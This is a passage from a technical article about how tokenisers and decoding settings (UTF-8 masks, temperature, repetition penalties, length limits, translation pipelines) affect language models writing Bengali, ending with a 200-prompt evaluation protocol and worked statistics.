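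The study gives no token counts after the change, but a rough estimate is possible. Under Llama 3's vocabulary, the average Bengali token covers 2.2 bytes. If every Bengali code point became one three-byte token, the text would need about a quarter fewer tokens, and the premium would fall from 5.5 to about 4. That is still more than twice GPT-4o's premium, because words would be split into single letters.

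The new tokens also compete with the old ones when the model writes. Suppose it gives the letter ক a probability of 60% and a space 40%. If the 60% is split equally between the new token for ক and the old token E0 A6, each has 30%, and the space becomes the most probable token. Churchill and Skiena call this "vote-splitting". One solution is to use the new tokens only for reading. The model then still writes with the old tokens, so its answers take as many tokens as before and can still contain broken characters.

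### Blocking invalid bytes

A UTF-8 mask is a program that removes any token that would make the text invalid UTF-8 before the software picks the next token. It follows the byte ranges in the Unicode standard, which Firestone and colleagues reproduce. It has to check every byte of a multi-byte token.

Suppose a model should write ক (E0 A6 95) and has just written E0 A6. The probabilities are invented:

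| Next token | Result | Without mask | With mask |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95 | ক, the right letter | 50% | 62.5% |
| 96 | খ, a wrong letter | 30% | 37.5% |
| E0 | Invalid bytes | 15% | 0% |
| End of answer | Unfinished character | 5% | 0% |

The mask rules out invalid text but makes a wrong letter more likely, because it spreads the removed probability over the remaining options. It has no effect on a fluent answer in Hindi.

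A stricter mask could permit only Bengali characters, but it would also block names and technical terms in Latin letters. A mask limited to the Bengali Unicode block would also stop the model from ending a sentence properly, because the Bengali full stop (।, U+0964) is in the Devanagari block.

A faulty mask can cause the errors it should prevent. In one version of the byte model, the mask was one token behind the output. After the first byte of a Chinese character, it still allowed only bytes that start a new character, which blocked every correct continuation. The output was almost entirely replacement characters, and for a time the researchers thought the model had not learned to encode Chinese.

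### Temperature, penalties and limits

Temperature controls how strongly random sampling favours the most probable tokens:

new probability ∝ (old probability)^(1 ÷ temperature)

Lowering the temperature to 0.5 raises the probability of ক in the masked example from 62.5% to 73.5% and reduces that of খ from 37.5% to 26.5%. Lower temperatures therefore reduce errors that arise by chance, but if the model had preferred খ, they would make the mistake more frequent. They can also make loops harder to leave. In *One Byte, One Token*, the number of science questions without an answer fell from 34 to 24 out of 198 when an early version of the model was switched from always picking the most probable byte to random sampling.

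Repetition penalties aim at loops directly. A frequency penalty lowers a token's score each time the token occurs:

new score = old score − penalty × number of occurrences so far

This may harm a script whose characters share their first bytes. Suppose a tokeniser writes each Bengali letter as E0 A6 and a final byte. In the middle of a word, the model gives E0 A6 a probability of 95%, and the other 5% goes to tokens it hasn't used yet, such as E0 A4, which begins most Devanagari letters. With a penalty of 0.2, subtracting 2 from a score divides that token's odds by about 7.4:

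| Bengali letters written | Subtracted from the score of E0 A6 | Probability of E0 A6 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 95% |
| 10 | 2 | 72% |
| 20 | 4 | 26% |

After 20 letters, the penalty would make the model more likely to switch out of Bengali than to continue in it, although nothing had gone wrong. Common English words also lose probability under such a penalty, but English has no token that begins nearly every letter. The calculation shows how the harm could arise, but no study described here has measured it in Bengali. A tokeniser with tokens for whole Bengali words would largely avoid this harm.

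Blocking repeated sequences can cause similar trouble. One early control for the byte model blocked bytes that would continue a repetition, and it intervened at 41% of steps because short repetitions are common in normal text. With this control, the model's accuracy on science questions fell from 60.6% to 53.0% when it answered without reasoning first. The researchers then switched to a control that ends the output only after a repetition has continued for 1,024 steps. For Bengali, looking for repeated words or signs in the decoded text would be safer than counting tokens.

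Length limits stop a loop from running up costs, but a limit chosen for English has to be multiplied by the premium. At a premium of 1.72, a limit of 500 tokens becomes about 860. A reasoning model also needs separate limits for its reasoning and its answer, or the reasoning can leave no tokens for the answer.

With limits and loop controls, the early byte model finished its reasoning on all 198 science questions, up from 126, but many of its answers were still wrong. Accuracy rose from 48.0% to 60.6% with each of three versions of the controls, compared with 85.9% for the original model.

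### Translating into English and back

A developer can translate a Bengali prompt into English, have the main model answer in English, and then translate the answer back into Bengali. The main model then reads and writes in the language it handles best, and its safety training applies more directly. Long reasoning and the conversation history can also stay in English, where they take fewer tokens.

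The translator still has to read and write Bengali, so this only moves the problem if the translator has an unsuitable tokeniser. Writing Bengali also seems to be the weaker step. In 2024, Mahfuz and colleagues tested translation in both directions and scored it with BLEU, which depends on matching words:

| Model | Bengali to English | English to Bengali |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 28.5 | 12.8 |
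| Llama 3 70B | 33.6 | 18.9 |
| Qwen 2 72B | 32.7 | 14.3 |
| NLLB 3.3B, a translation model | 31.0 | 19.7 |

The gap probably exaggerates the difference in quality, because Bengali words have more endings and are harder to match exactly. The models are also old, and current ones may do much better.

Translating into English loses some information, however good the translator is. Bengali has three words for "you", from the respectful আপনি to the intimate তুই, so the translator has to guess which to use when translating back into Bengali. The pronoun সে can mean "he" or "she", and the English version usually has to use one or the other. Local terms and insults may lose their force, which could hide a harmful request or make a harmless one look dangerous. Translation doesn't work at all for tasks that depend on the exact Bengali wording, such as proofreading or copying a land record.

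Translated text can also have its own style. Mahfuz and colleagues examined a set of Bengali paraphrases made by translating sentences into another language and back. Llama 3 70B scored only 10.2 BLEU on it, although the model's paraphrases were valid. After brief training on the set, the much smaller Llama 3 8B scored 27.0, and its word choice and grammar became closer to those of the reference text.

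### A test on 200 pairs of prompts

Before using a model in Bengali, a deployer can compare its Bengali and English answers to prompts typical of the intended use. Bengali speakers should write or check the Bengali prompts. Both prompts in each pair should use the real service's settings and include the same instructions about answer length, and the software should save complete answers instead of the pieces shown on screen.

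1. **Premium.** Calculate it from the total tokens in the prompts, then do the same for the answers, since their length also affects the bill.
2. **Fallback rate.** Calculate it for the Bengali prompts. With a byte-level tokeniser, count all incomplete tokens as well as single bytes. This requires access to the tokeniser, whereas many services report only token counts.
3. **Invalid characters.** Decode each whole answer at once and look for �. Ignore one at the very end if the length limit cut the last character in half.
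4. **Wrong-script share.** Divide the letters outside the Bengali script by all letters, leaving out names and terms that belong in Latin script. Flag an answer above 10%, and list any Devanagari letters separately, because one wrong letter in a long answer would fall far below that threshold.
5. **Loops.** Flag any answer that repeats the same eight words three times in a row or the same sign 20 times, then have someone read it.
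6. **Truncated answers.** Count the answers that stopped at the length limit. Run them again with twice the limit to see which were loops and which just needed more room.

Suppose the English prompts have 20,000 tokens and the Bengali ones 36,000, of which 1,800 are single bytes. The premium is 1.8 and the fallback rate 5%. The answers give these invented results:

| Answers with | English | Bengali | Bengali rate | 95% interval |
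|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invalid characters | 0 | 2 | 1% | 0.3% to 3.6% |
| Too much wrong script | 0 | 8 | 4% | 2.0% to 7.7% |
| Loops | 1 | 6 | 3% | 1.4% to 6.4% |
| Truncation | 4 | 30 | 15% | 10.7% to 20.6% |

The last column gives the range of true rates that fit the result reasonably well, provided that the prompts resemble a random sample of real use. It comes from Wilson's formula, which also works for rates near zero:

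interval = [p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)] ÷ (1 + z²/n)

Here p is the measured rate, n is 200 and z is 1.96. The English test produced no invalid characters, but the interval is 0% to 1.9%, so they could still occur. A failure that affects one answer in 500 has a 67% chance of not appearing in the test.

The prompts come in pairs, so the deployer can also look at the pairs where only one language failed. If the six Bengali loops and the single English loop came from different pairs, Bengali did worse in six of those seven pairs. If both languages looped equally often, a split at least that uneven would still happen by chance one time in eight, so the deployer would need more prompts to be confident of a difference. Loops also vary between runs of the same prompt. The original version of the model in *One Byte, One Token* repeated itself in two of ten attempts at one long Chinese task,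 but in none of three later attempts. The paper recommends running a prompt at least ten times to check for repetition. Those runs show how often that prompt fails, but ten runs of 20 prompts still cover only 20 prompts and cannot replace a test of 200.
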